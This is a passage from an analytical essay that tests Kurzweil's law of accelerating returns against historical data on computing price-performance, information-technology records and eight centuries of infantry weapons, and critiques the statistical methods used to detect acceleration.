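Tuomi would still question whether calculation is the right thing to measure. He argues that computing power has no single definition because it depends on the task, and that new software uses up much of the added power. Moore complained that many things took longer on his 196 MHz Pentium with Windows 95 than they had on a 60 MHz machine with Windows 3.1. These points are a strong objection to reading Kurzweil's chart as a record of how useful computers have become, but they do not show that the chart is wrong about calculations per dollar.

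### Before and after 1945

Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices from the nineteenth century to 2006 and measured their speed as a multiple of the speed of calculation by hand. His series is long enough to show where the bend in Kurzweil's chart comes from.

Before the 1940s, computing performance improved by only about 3% a year, roughly as fast as productivity in the economy as a whole. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion in Tokyo won four out of five contests against the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. From 1945 onwards, performance per dollar improved by an average of 45% a year, doubling about every 18 months. A statistical test gave 1944 as the most likely date of the break, although neighbouring years fit nearly as well.

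Kurzweil's formula implies that computing per dollar rose about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, whereas growth of 3% a year would give a little over threefold. Nordhaus warns that his early data are crude. He had price and performance figures that he considered reasonably reliable for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same machine could differ threefold. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) adds that figures from an earlier version of his work appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude. Still, an error large enough to turn threefold into 6,000-fold would be hard to reconcile with the speed of human clerks doing calculations, which is known quite well.

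If Nordhaus is right, much of the bend comes from one event, the replacement of mechanical calculators by electronic computers. The curve would then be two exponentials joined at a breakpoint. Kurzweil's law requires the pace to keep rising after the switch, even if he can call the switch itself a change of paradigm.

The fall in the cost of computing sped up for a time. Nordhaus found that the cost of a computation fell 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after 1980, with a clear acceleration from 1985. Progress was fastest in 1945–1955 and 1985–1995 and slowed to 22% a year in the 1970s, for reasons Nordhaus could not identify. This uneven path does not fit a double exponential, in which every decade is faster than the one before.

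His data end just before the next change. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended his approach to 2022, using standard speed tests and the release prices of processors. The table converts both studies' results into the number of years the cost of computation took to halve, and compares them with the doubling time of Kurzweil's formula in the middle of each period. CPUs are general-purpose processors. GPUs are graphics processors, which carry out many simple calculations at once and now do most of the computation in AI.

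| Period | Hardware | Measured halving time (years) | Kurzweil's formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1980 | Computers | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980–2006 | Computers | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 21 | 1.0 |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 3.7 | 1.0 |

The GPU rows are based on the assumption that Coyle and Hampton used base-10 logarithms, as they did for CPUs. The formula works well for the second half of the twentieth century, the period most of Kurzweil's machines come from, but diverges from every later measurement.

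The engineering reason is that around 2004 smaller transistors stopped using proportionally less power. Until then, a chip with twice as many transistors needed no more electricity. Afterwards, heat kept manufacturers from raising clock speeds, so they put several processors on each chip instead. The extra processors help with work that can be split into parallel pieces but do much less for a single task. Consistent with this, Coyle and Hampton found that after 2015 the cost of one kind of parallel work on CPUs still halved in about six years, while the cost of running a single task with decimal arithmetic rose.

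The figure of 21 years is an average over such tests and looks too pessimistic on its own, since buyers with parallel work moved to GPUs. But an index that also includes GPUs depends on how much weight they get. If their share of computing was 1% in 2006 and grew 10% a year, the halving time for the cost of computation after 2015 was 16 years. If the share grew 30% a year, the halving time was less than four years. Nobody has good data on the share. Every version shows a slowdown, but its starting year is less certain than the table suggests, because Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as dividing dates before fitting the lines.

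### A target the industry set for itself

Chip makers planned by Moore's law, so the trend might have lasted because people expected it to. From the 1990s, experts from across the industry drew up a shared roadmap for future chips. A firm that believed its rivals would keep to the schedule had to keep to it too, and journalists began to describe the law as a rule the industry had to follow to survive. Makers of manufacturing equipment also knew from the roadmap what their customers would need and when.

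At the start of the 1960s, Robert Noyce of Fairchild promised to sell integrated circuits for much less than they then cost to make, counting on costs to fall. The low prices brought in large orders, which helped bring costs down. Tuomi writes that the industry kept "falling forward" in the hope that Moore's law would hold.

Tuomi nonetheless rejects the idea that the law drove the industry. He thinks outside demand repeatedly rescued the industry. In the late 1960s chip makers could build complex circuits but had too few uses for them, until calculators and computer memory supplied the orders. The IBM PC and Microsoft's software revived demand in the mid-1980s, and the Internet did so in the 1990s. When demand was weak, belief in the trend was not enough to sustain investment. In the 1985 slump Intel had a leading one-megabit memory chip ready but gave up the memory business rather than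 spend $400 million on factories.

The roadmap's target was also flexible, so the industry could appear to be on schedule by changing the schedule when it fell behind. The 2001 edition defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but based its near-term forecasts for microprocessors on a doubling every three years.

Shared expectations probably steadied the pace of improvement for several decades. They cannot have started the rapid improvement, since Nordhaus found it from 1945, twenty years before Moore's article. They also could not keep clock speeds rising after 2004. The more the trend depended on a plan, the less it looks like a law, because firms can abandon a plan that costs too much. The cost of a new chip factory grew roughly exponentially and had reached $2 billion by 2002, and the number of researchers needed to sustain the trend also rose steeply.

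### The formula against 2023 hardware

Kurzweil fitted his formula to twentieth-century machines, so any later year is a genuine test. These are its values.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2005 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2030 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8 |

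Kurzweil predicted that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the rate he estimated is needed to simulate the functions of a human brain.

It bought about a hundredth as much. The table below compares the formula with three products on sale that year. "Bits" refers to numerical precision. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. The figures in the last two rows also include the speed gained from a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero.

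| Product and price | Arithmetic | Operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall against the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,600 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210-fold |
| AMD RX 7600, $270 | 32-bit | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 135-fold |
| Nvidia H100, about $30,600 | 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 83-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,600 | 8-bit, skipping zeros | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 13-fold |

Even the most generous row falls short by more than a factor of ten, and that row is hard to justify as a continuation of the old series. 8-bit numbers are precise enough for neural networks but not for most of the scientific and business work that the earlier machines did. The table also favours Kurzweil by using the makers' peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and by leaving out the price of the computer that a graphics card or chip needs.

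Inflation makes little difference to the shortfall. American consumer prices rose by about three quarters between 2000 and 2023, so if the formula's $1,000 is in 2000 dollars, the shortfall shrinks by a factor of less than two. Profit margins matter more, since Nvidia could charge far more for an H100 than it cost to make. But even if every price in the table had been three quarters lower, 32-bit computing would still have fallen short by a factor of more than 30.

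The hundredfold miss amounts to a delay of only about seven years, because the formula reached the 32-bit level of the RTX 4090 in late 2015. On a chart that covers 21 powers of ten since 1900, a gap of two powers of ten takes up less than a tenth of the height, so an enthusiast can add the 2023 point by eye and believe that the trend has held.

Doubling every 18 months, a rule for which Tuomi found little support, would have given a better forecast for 2023 than Kurzweil's formula. Starting from the formula's own value for 2000, this rule gives 1.0 × 10¹⁴ in 2023, in the middle of the range for real products. Keeping the formula's doubling time fixed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years gives 1.4 × 10¹⁵, which is too high. The forecast failed because Kurzweil assumed a pace that was already too fast and then let it rise further.

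Kurzweil's own later figures also show that growth fell short of his formula. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, a doubling roughly every 16 months. His formula implies a rise of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, which is about 20 times as much. Most of the products above fall short of the curve by more than 20-fold, so it was probably already several times too high when he published it.

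He writes that progress has continued to accelerate and that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", and does not present the figure as a miss. Yet he now describes the trend as exponential growth, a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is the pattern he said in 2001 that he had not found. The new chart also begins in 1939 and leaves out the mechanical calculators, to compare like with like. That is reasonable, but it removes the slow early stretch that gave the old chart most of its bend.

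The new chart plots the best price-performance achieved to date, so it is a record series. When CPU progress slowed, GPUs and then chips made for AI set the records, and the line kept climbing. This is the right way to draw the chart for someone who wants to train a neural network, but the line after 2005 represents hardware that CPU-only programs cannot use.

### Waiting for the next paradigm

Defenders of the double exponential attribute the slowdown to the end of a paradigm's S-curve, where growth always slows, and argue that anyone who extrapolates from such a short period will be too pessimistic. The 1970s offer some support for this. Progress slowed to 22% a year, and a forecaster in 1979 might well have announced the end of the trend, but the next two decades were among the fastest on record.

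That recovery, however, came within an existing paradigm. Nordhaus stresses that the gains of the three decades before 2006 came from one basic design, with processors descended from Intel's first microprocessor of 1971. In Kurzweil's scheme, these processors all belong to the integrated-circuit paradigm. A slowdown and a revival within one paradigm do not fit a simple S-curve, and they give no reason to expect a successor to arrive when progress with the old technique slows.

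GPUs and AI chips are the closest thing to a successor that computing has had since 2005, and the comparison with 2023 already includes them. Without them, the formula's error would have been much larger. Coyle and Hampton estimate that the cost of CPU computing fell by a factor of about a hundred between 2000 and 2022, while the formula requires a factor of two million.

Lower precision has helped keep the advertised figures rising, but it can't do so for long. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 5.2 × 10¹³ per $1,000, the same per dollar as the RTX 4090 two years earlier. By counting 4-bit operations and again skipping zeros, Nvidia advertised a figure equivalent to 1.7 × 10¹⁵ per $1,000, still only a thirtieth of the formula's value for that date. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more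 are possible before a number has a single bit.

A new paradigm could still come, perhaps from optical computing or from circuits that store information in the spin of electrons. To restore the trend by 2030, it would have to raise computing per dollar to at least 20,000 times its 2023 level of about 10¹⁴, doubling it every five or six months for seven years. Nordhaus's series shows no seven-year period of growth nearly that fast. The required increase also grows with each year of delay, because the formula's doubling time keeps shrinking.

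## Six information-technology records since the nineteenth century

Much of the acceleration in computing per dollar may come from one event, the arrival of the electronic computer. If progress in data storage and communications also accelerated, acceleration would look more like a general property of information technology. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, an engineering researcher at MIT, published the data for such a comparison in 2006. They measured how well people could perform a function, such as storing information, whatever device they used, so one series can run from punch cards to optical disks.

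| Function | Performance | Performance per dollar | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Information per unit of volume | Information per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transmission | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometre and per dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | Million instructions per second | Million instructions per second, per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

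Prices are in 2004 dollars, and five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. All six are record series, which suit patchy historical data because a researcher needs to find only the best device of each period.

Koh and Magee fitted a constant growth rate to each series. *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* (Amaya and Magee, 2008) gives the resulting rates as 19% to 37% a year, or a doubling roughly every two to four years. In 2011 Nagy and colleagues reanalysed the same data, leaving out one supercomputer from 2001 whose figures Magee had confirmed were wrong, and concluded that growth had sped up in all six series.

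### Errors that come in runs

Koh and Magee's model was

ln y(t) = α + βt + ε(t)

where y is performance, β is the growth rate and ε is the distance of an observation from the trend. Simple regression assumes that the trend is straight and that each error is independent of the others. Nagy and colleagues found that the six series violate both assumptions.

Neighbouring errors in a record series tend to be alike, because a machine far ahead of its time sets a level that the next record has to exceed. Regression, however, treats every observation as separate evidence. If ten records in a row lie above the line because of one lucky design, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations, and a test that doesn't account for this will too often indicate a bend where there is none.

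Nagy and colleagues therefore let the correlation between two errors fade with the time between them:

correlation = e^(−|t − t′|/ρ)

If ρ is 10 years, the correlation between errors is 0.90 when they are one year apart, 0.37 at ten years and 0.05 at thirty. They estimated ρ separately for each series and chose this formula because it fitted better than three alternatives.

### A parameter for the bend

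They also replaced the straight trend with a more flexible one:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As the shape parameter λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). A positive λ gives slower growth than that, and a negative λ gives a hyperbola. The doubling time at any moment is

0.693 · (1 + λ(α + βt)) / β

so it changes by 0.693λ years each year. As an invented example, suppose that λ is −0.1 and that the doubling time was 8 years in 1900. It would fall to 4.5 years in 1950 and 1.1 years in 2000, and would reach zero in 2015, when the formula gives infinite performance.

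For the real data, the estimated λ was below zero in all six series, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. On every fitted curve, performance therefore doubled faster in 1950 than in 1900, and faster still in 2000. Each curve also has a date at which performance becomes infinite, but the estimates of that date were too uncertain to use as forecasts.

Koh and Magee could read the same data as exponential because a straight line can fit a bent series well. In the invented example, a straight line through one observation per decade from 1900 to 2000 accounts for 93% of the variation in the logarithm of performance, even though the doubling time falls from eight years to one. A later survey by Magee's group, *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014), found good straight-line fits in all 28 technologies it covered, but these fits do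 not rule out a bend either.

### Testing for one change of pace

A hyperbola is not the only alternative to constant growth. Nagy and colleagues also fitted two exponentials joined at a breakpoint τ:

ln y(t) = α + βt before τ, and α + βt + γ(t − τ) after it

The growth rate is β before the breakpoint τ and β + γ after it. The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned the researchers that a person who picks the segments by eye can make the data support almost any story, so they used the fitting procedure to set τ.

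They compared this curve with the single exponential by a likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood of a curve measures how probable it makes the observed data. Two extra parameters can never make the best fit worse, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than luck would usually produce. With two extra parameters, the standard calculation is simple:

p = e^(−G)

G is the gain in log-likelihood, and p is the chance of a gain at least that large if growth was constant. A gain of 3 gives p = 0.05, and a gain of 5 gives p = 0.007. Nagy and colleagues found statistically significant gains in all six series. The p-values are approximate because τ has no true value if the growth rate never changed, so the standard calculation does not strictly apply.

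A bigger doubt is whether the effect of a lucky year fades. In the model of Nagy and colleagues it does, and performance returns to the curve. In a random walk with drift the effect is permanent, so a series with a constant average rate can wander far from a straight line over a century. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, studies of large datasets agree that a random walk around a constant rate best describes technological progress. Nagy and colleagues' model can approximate such a walk only if ρ is long compared with the whole series. Strictly, they rejected only constant growth with temporary deviations.

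### Ranking the curves with BIC

With constant growth out of the running, the question is which kind of acceleration the data support. A curve with more parameters has an unfair advantage in any comparison of fit, so Nagy and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which charges a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the likelihood. The preferred curve is the one with the lowest score. The table gives an invented example with 40 observations, so each parameter adds ln 40, or about 3.7 points, to the score. Two of the parameters in every curve describe the size and persistence of the errors.

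| Curve | Parameters | ln L | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | −20 | 14.8 | 54.8 |
| Hyperbola | 5 | −14 | 18.4 | 46.4 |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | −12 | 22.1 | 46.1 |

If two curves were thought equally likely beforehand, a difference of d points corresponds to odds of roughly e^(d/2) to 1. In the example, the odds favour the two-piece curve over the exponential by about 75 to 1, but over the hyperbola by only 1.2 to 1. Someone who had even a mild prior reason to expect smooth acceleration should still prefer the hyperbola.

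The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in every series except transmission speed in kilobits per second. The double exponential, Kurzweil's choice, scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six series. Nagy and colleagues judged the differences far too small to rank the three. A second criterion, AIC, which penalizes extra parameters less, gave similar results.

They nonetheless expected the two-piece curve to predict badly, since anyone who allows two trends has no reason to exclude a third. They thought the double exponential might predict best. They also declined to treat their breakpoints as technological revolutions, although Nordhaus had treated his break in the 1940s as one.

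This leaves open the main point of Kurzweil's law, that the growth rate itself keeps rising. If the rate rose only once, a historian can look for the invention or spending that raised it, and has no reason to expect another rise.

Two earlier writers had drawn different curves through similar data. In *What Next?*, Jim Gray described computing per dollar as three exponentials. It doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. The roboticist Hans Moravec plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 and saw faster-than-exponential growth. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) described a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, and then a thousandfold gain per decade. Those figures amount to doublings every four years, two years and one year, so they are also consistent with three successive exponentials.

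### How records can create a bend

A series that includes only records can accelerate even if no technology in it does. Suppose one storage technology doubles in performance every ten years, and a new one starts at a hundredth of that performance but doubles every two years. The new technology takes over after about 17 years, and the doubling time of the record drops from ten years to two, even though each technology improved at a constant rate.

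A technology that starts below the record can overtake it only by improving faster, so every such takeover makes the record series steeper. The growth rate can fall only when the leading technology slows, or when a new one enters above the old record and then improves more slowly. A series that runs from punch cards to optical disks, or from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, could include several takeovers.

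Users do get faster improvement, so the acceleration in such a series is real for them. But it comes from selection among technologies that improve at different rates, requires no feedback from one generation to the next, and lasts only as long as challengers that improve even faster keep appearing. This reconciles the acceleration in the six series with the steady rates that Magee's group reports for narrower fields. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, those fields include electric motors and magnetic resonance imaging, and their growth rates differ widely.

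Energy transport shows the pattern clearly. According to Amaya and Magee, the best performance improved by about 1.2% a year while mechanical systems led. When electrical transmission took the lead late in the nineteenth century, the rate of improvement rose to 11% a year, but performance itself did not jump.

The number of devices that historians know about also matters. If 100 devices differed only by chance and the technology never improved, about five would still set records by beating every earlier device. Most of those records would come early, so progress would appear to slow. In that case, the record rule makes acceleration harder to find.

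The effect can reverse when later periods are better documented. Suppose that devices typically differ from the average of their time by a factor of three. The best of two known devices will then be about twice as good as the average one, and the best of 100 about 16 times as good. If the number of known devices per period rose from two to 100 over fifty years, this would add about 4% a year to the growth of the record. That is small compared with growth of 19% to 37% a year, but the tests are for changes in the growth rate, and 4 percentage points is a noticeable change.

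Another weakness of raw speed records is that they partly reflect how much the buyer of the world's fastest computer was willing to spend, so growing supercomputer budgets push them up. Bigger budgets can't fully explain the bend, because Nagy and colleagues found the same acceleration in the three series measured per dollar.

A record series can also grow at a steady rate. Amaya and Magee applied the same record rule to wireless communication and found that spectral efficiency, the bits per second a system sends through each hertz of radio spectrum, grew steadily by about 15% a year from 1901 to 2009. Better methods of encoding signals accounted for most of that growth.

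### A century with few early observations

Growth in the speed of wireless transmission did accelerate. Amaya and Magee found that the speed grew by 5% a year from 1895 to 1979 and by 51% a year afterwards, and they credited the change to cellular networks, which divide an area into small cells that can reuse the same frequencies. A single exponential accounted for only 65% of the variation, while separate exponentials for the two periods accounted for 98% and 91%.

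The evidence for the slow segment is weaker than the 98% figure suggests. The published fit and significance level imply that the segment contains only four observations over 84 years, and any smooth rise through so few points will look close to a straight line. Amaya and Magee also chose the dividing date by looking at the chart, which Jurvetson warned against. The later segment is more secure, with about eleven points. The 5% rate could be off by a good deal without changing the conclusion that growth sped up, but four points cannot show whether it did so suddenly in 1979 or gradually over the preceding decades.

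The same problem affects long records of transmission by cable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* favours a double exponential for the capacity of communication lines, but the underlying data give only broad types of system and leave out minor improvements. Optical fibre therefore looks like a sudden leap, although AI Impacts thinks it probably beat the best coaxial cables of the time by no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress at the earlier rate. A curve fitted to such data depends heavily on which minor improvements they include.

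### A derivation from chance

In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derived their flexible curve from a model of how innovations arrive. In the model, an innovation needs many separate things, such as materials and tools, and is complete only when the last of them is ready. F(t) is the probability that the innovation is complete by date t.

They assumed that the cost of a technology depends only on F, falls as F rises and never goes below zero. They also assumed that the costs of independent technologies add up. The probability that two independent innovations have both arrived is the product of their separate probabilities, so the cost formula has to turn multiplication into addition. Apart from a constant factor, only the logarithm does this, which gives

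cost = −ln F(t), and performance = −1 / ln F(t)

Early on, F is close to zero and the cost is very high. As the innovation becomes almost certain to have arrived, the cost falls towards zero.

The type of growth now depends on how long the slowest requirement can take. Suppose there are n requirements and each unfinished one has the same chance k of completion per year. Then F(t) = (1 − e^(−kt))^n, and the cost soon approaches n · e^(−kt), so performance grows exponentially. If very long delays are common, performance grows more slowly, as a power of time. If every requirement is sure to be ready by a certain date, cost reaches zero on that date and performance follows a hyperbola.

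These cases correspond to the three distributions that statisticians use for the largest of many random values, and together they reproduce the formula with λ. Hyperbolic growth can arise in this model without feedback, since nothing in it makes one innovation speed up the next. However, the model is a weak explanation of the six series, because Nagy and colleagues had no data on requirements or their completion times and inferred which case applied from the same curves they wanted to explain. The hyperbolic case also needs a final date by which every problem is solved, and it is hard to see what would impose one on storage or computing.

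### What happened after the data ended

Nagy and colleagues called their own results unreliable for forecasting, because they had fitted and compared the curves on the same data. A fairer test evaluates each curve on data not used to fit it, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does with recent AI results. Koh and Magee published their series in 2006, so data on later hardware provide such a test.

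In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber extended part of the dataset in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. They added newer processors from hardware review sites and found that instructions per second per dollar had continued to grow exponentially. This counts against the hyperbola, which requires doubling times to keep shrinking. The slowdown in processors that Coyle and Hampton found after 2005 counts against it more strongly. The two results may differ because a count of instructions includes the work of all the processors on a chip, whereas some speed tests can use only one.

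Storage slowed more clearly. The price of hard-disk space had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while, then stayed fairly flat up to the time Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote. Computer memory, which is not among the six series, slowed without any disaster. For twenty years manufacturers had quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once.

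Purchasing records show a similar pattern without the record rule. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013), a study for particle physicists, charts what $1 million bought for several large experiments over three decades. Computing power doubled about every 1.3 years on average, and disk capacity grew at nearly that rate. The figures were compatible with a marked slowdown from about 2010. Network capacity per dollar jumped when governments deregulated telecommunications and ended the monopolies of European state telephone companies. Someone looking only at a chart of capacity per dollar could easily mistake this legal change for a technical breakthrough.

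## Eight centuries of small arms and a measure chosen for regularity

Each of the six information-technology series tracks one quantity, such as bits per dollar. Many technologies, including small arms, have no single measure of progress that experts accept. A longbow shoots faster than an early musket, a musket ball carries far more energy than an arrow, and an assault rifle outranges both with a much lighter bullet. In *Discovering a Regularity*, a US Army Research Laboratory study, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) looked for a measure that would put all such weapons on one curve.

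The dataset covers more than 120 infantry weapons, mostly Western European and American, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. A weapon qualified if it fired a projectile, served as a foot soldier's main weapon and could be operated by one person, which excluded pistols and crewed machine guns. Ordinary weapons count as much as outstanding ones because the data are not limited to weapons that set a new record.

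Kott and colleagues described each weapon by four attributes: muzzle velocity (the projectile's speed as it leaves the weapon), maximum effective range, projectile mass and maximum rate of fire. They found no regular trend in any one attribute. Effective range was 75 metres for both the longbow of 1180 and the British army's Brown Bess musket of 1722. Rate of fire fell when guns replaced bows and then rose more than a hundredfold. The projectile's energy rose from about 110 joules for the longbow to 3,100 for a musket of 1595, then fell to 1,700 for an assault rifle of 2008.

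### One score from four attributes

In 1973 Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson had found that a weighted sum of the logarithms of a jet engine's attributes tracked the date of its introduction. Kott and colleagues adapted this idea. Their score S is

S = k · V^a · D^b · M^c · R^d

where V is muzzle velocity, D is range, M is projectile mass, R is rate of fire and k is a constant. The exponents are the weights. The researchers fitted the weights together with a curve over time, choosing both so that the scores would lie as close as possible to the curve. They named the result a "figure of regularity" and left open whether it measures performance.

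With the curve they preferred, the formulas are (in base-10 logarithms)

log S = −5.96 + 2.0 log V + 2.35 log D + 0.61 log M + 0.39 log R

log S ≈ 1.0 + 0.00000827 · (year − 1200)²

The table applies both formulas to the eight weapons the study lists as examples. A difference of 1 in the last two columns means a tenfold difference in the score.

| Weapon | Year | Projectile (g) | Shots per minute | Range (m) | Velocity (m/s) | log S | Curve |
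|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 102 | 5 | 75 | 47 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Crossbow | 1250 | 84 | 2 | 75 | 45 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Handgonne (early hand-held gun) | 1350 | 38 | 0.5 | 25 | 149 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 28 | 1 | 50 | 240 | 1.84 | 1.54 |
| Wheel-lock musket | 1595 | 30 | 1 | 75 | 456 | 2.84 | 2.29 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 32 | 3 | 75 | 457 | 3.04 | 3.25 |
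| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 20 | 7 | 270 | 437 | 4.33 | 4.71 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 4.1 | 700 | 550 | 900 | 6.04 | 6.40 |

These weapons miss the curve by factors of 1.6 to 3.5, which is small compared with the almost 40,000-fold rise from the longbow to the M27. The curve is superexponential, with a doubling time that falls from 182 years in 1300 to 36 years in 1700 and 22 years in 2018. It also starts oddly, with zero growth in 1200, and extending the formula further back implies that weapons were getting worse until then.

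### Five curves, each with its own weights

Kott and colleagues tried five curves. In the quadratic exponential above, the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year. In the cubic exponential, it rises with the square of time. The double exponential is Kurzweil's formula. The piecewise exponential changes slope in 1832, a date they took from the historian John Lienhard, who argued that technology in general began to improve much faster then. The date also suits small arms, because the percussion cap, the Minié ball and the Dreyse gun all appeared between the 1820s and the 1840s.

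They held the weight on velocity at 2.0 throughout, so that the score would resemble kinetic energy, and obtained these results.

| Curve | Weight on range | Weight on mass | Weight on rate of fire | R² | BIC | Average hindcast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.81 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.942 | −303 | 13.3% |
| Quadratic exponential | 2.35 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.955 | −326 | 11.2% |
| Cubic exponential | 2.70 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.950 | −315 | 17.9% |
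| Double exponential | 2.20 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.955 | −318 | 11.4% |
| Piecewise exponential | 1.64 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.961 | −334 | 15.3% |

R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, and a lower BIC is better. The piecewise curve has the best score on both, but Kott and colleagues judged the quadratic best overall because it has two parameters rather than four, has the lowest hindcast error, and comes second or equal second on R² and BIC.

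The parameter count should carry no extra weight, since BIC already penalizes it. The hindcast error is therefore the only reason to prefer the quadratic to the piecewise curve. The quadratic's lead over the double exponential is doubtful as well. The two have the same R², so most of the 8-point gap in BIC must be the penalty for the double exponential's third parameter. But that parameter only multiplies the whole curve by a constant, which k in the score already does. The quadratic has no such parameter and is scaled only by k, as the 1.0 in its formula shows, so the two curves are equally flexible.

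The odds of about 55 to 1 usually implied by the piecewise curve's 8-point BIC lead over the quadratic are unreliable here. BIC is meant for comparing curves fitted to the same data, but each of these five curves has its own weights and is therefore fitted to a different set of scores.

### How the weights decide whether progress speeds up

Suppose two attributes each improve in sudden steps. Over five periods, the logarithm of one goes 0, 2, 2, 4, 4 and that of the other goes 0, 0, 2, 2, 4. Their sum is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, which is a straight line. A procedure that searches for the smoothest combination will find this sum, even though neither attribute improved steadily. The sum also gives the two attributes equal weight, though nobody has shown that users valued them equally.

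For small arms, the choice of weights affects even the type of growth. The wheel-lock musket of 1595 is almost exactly halfway in time between the longbow and the M27, dividing the record into two periods of just over 400 years each. The table shows the factor by which the score rose in each period under each of the five published sets of weights.

| Weights fitted with | Longbow to wheel-lock musket | Wheel-lock musket to M27 |
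|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 49 | 60 |
| Quadratic exponential | 24 | 1,600 |
| Cubic exponential | 10 | 100,000 |
| Double exponential | 26 | 1,200 |
| Piecewise exponential | 22 | 3,700 |

The three weapons are the same in every row. With the weights fitted with the exponential, they improved at nearly the same rate in both periods, but with the other weights, growth sped up enormously. The score's growth is therefore almost constant or accelerating depending on which pattern is assumed, with R² above 0.94 in either case. A close fit to the curve cannot show that progress followed it, because the researchers chose the score to make the fit close.

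### Are the weights plausible?

Kott and colleagues reply, in effect, that some weights make more sense than others. The exponential gives rate of fire a weight of 0.02, so the 140-fold rise from the longbow to the M27 improves the score by only 10%. They were inclined to reject the exponential because they found this implausible, given how hard armies had worked to make weapons fire faster. The journal version of the study, *Anticipating the Next Technology* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2021), omits this argument.

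The argument is good because it uses knowledge from outside the fit. It rules out constant growth more convincingly than the small differences in R² do. But it doesn't favour the quadratic over the piecewise curve, whose weight of 0.65 on rate of fire is just as sensible.

Their other remarks about the weights are less persuasive. They note that the weight on rate of fire is positive, as one would expect, but their formula allowed only weights of zero or more. They also rewrite the score as kinetic energy times three corrections, and interpret the negative correction for mass as the burden of carrying heavy ammunition. But the weight on mass in the full formula is positive, so a heavier bullet at the same speed always scores higher, even though projectiles have become 25 times lighter since 1180.

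An older index can serve as a comparison because nobody fitted it to dates. In the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), the military historian Trevor Dupuy scored weapons by multiplying judgements of their hourly rate of fire, number of targets per strike, effect of a hit, range, accuracy and reliability. The longbow scores 34, the arquebus (or harquebus) 10 and the seventeenth-century musket 19. The eighteenth-century flintlock scores 47, the mid-nineteenth-century rifle 154 and the American Springfield rifle of 1903 778.

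Guns did improve at an increasing pace on Dupuy's index, with a 2.5-fold gain between the musket and the flintlock and a fivefold gain in the half century before 1903. But the index does not show eight centuries of steady acceleration, because no gun scored higher than the longbow until the eighteenth-century flintlock. In the fitted score, by contrast, the harquebus of 1455 is already more than twice as good as the longbow.

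Much of the disagreement is about range. Dupuy chose his range formula "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively", and under it a rise from 100 to 800 yards increases a weapon's score by 44%. With the quadratic's weight, the same rise multiplies the score by 132. Dupuy also gives the longbow an effective range of 250 yards (229 metres), three times the figure that Kott and colleagues use. His figure would raise the longbow's score 14-fold, to a level the fitted curve doesn't reach until around 1640.

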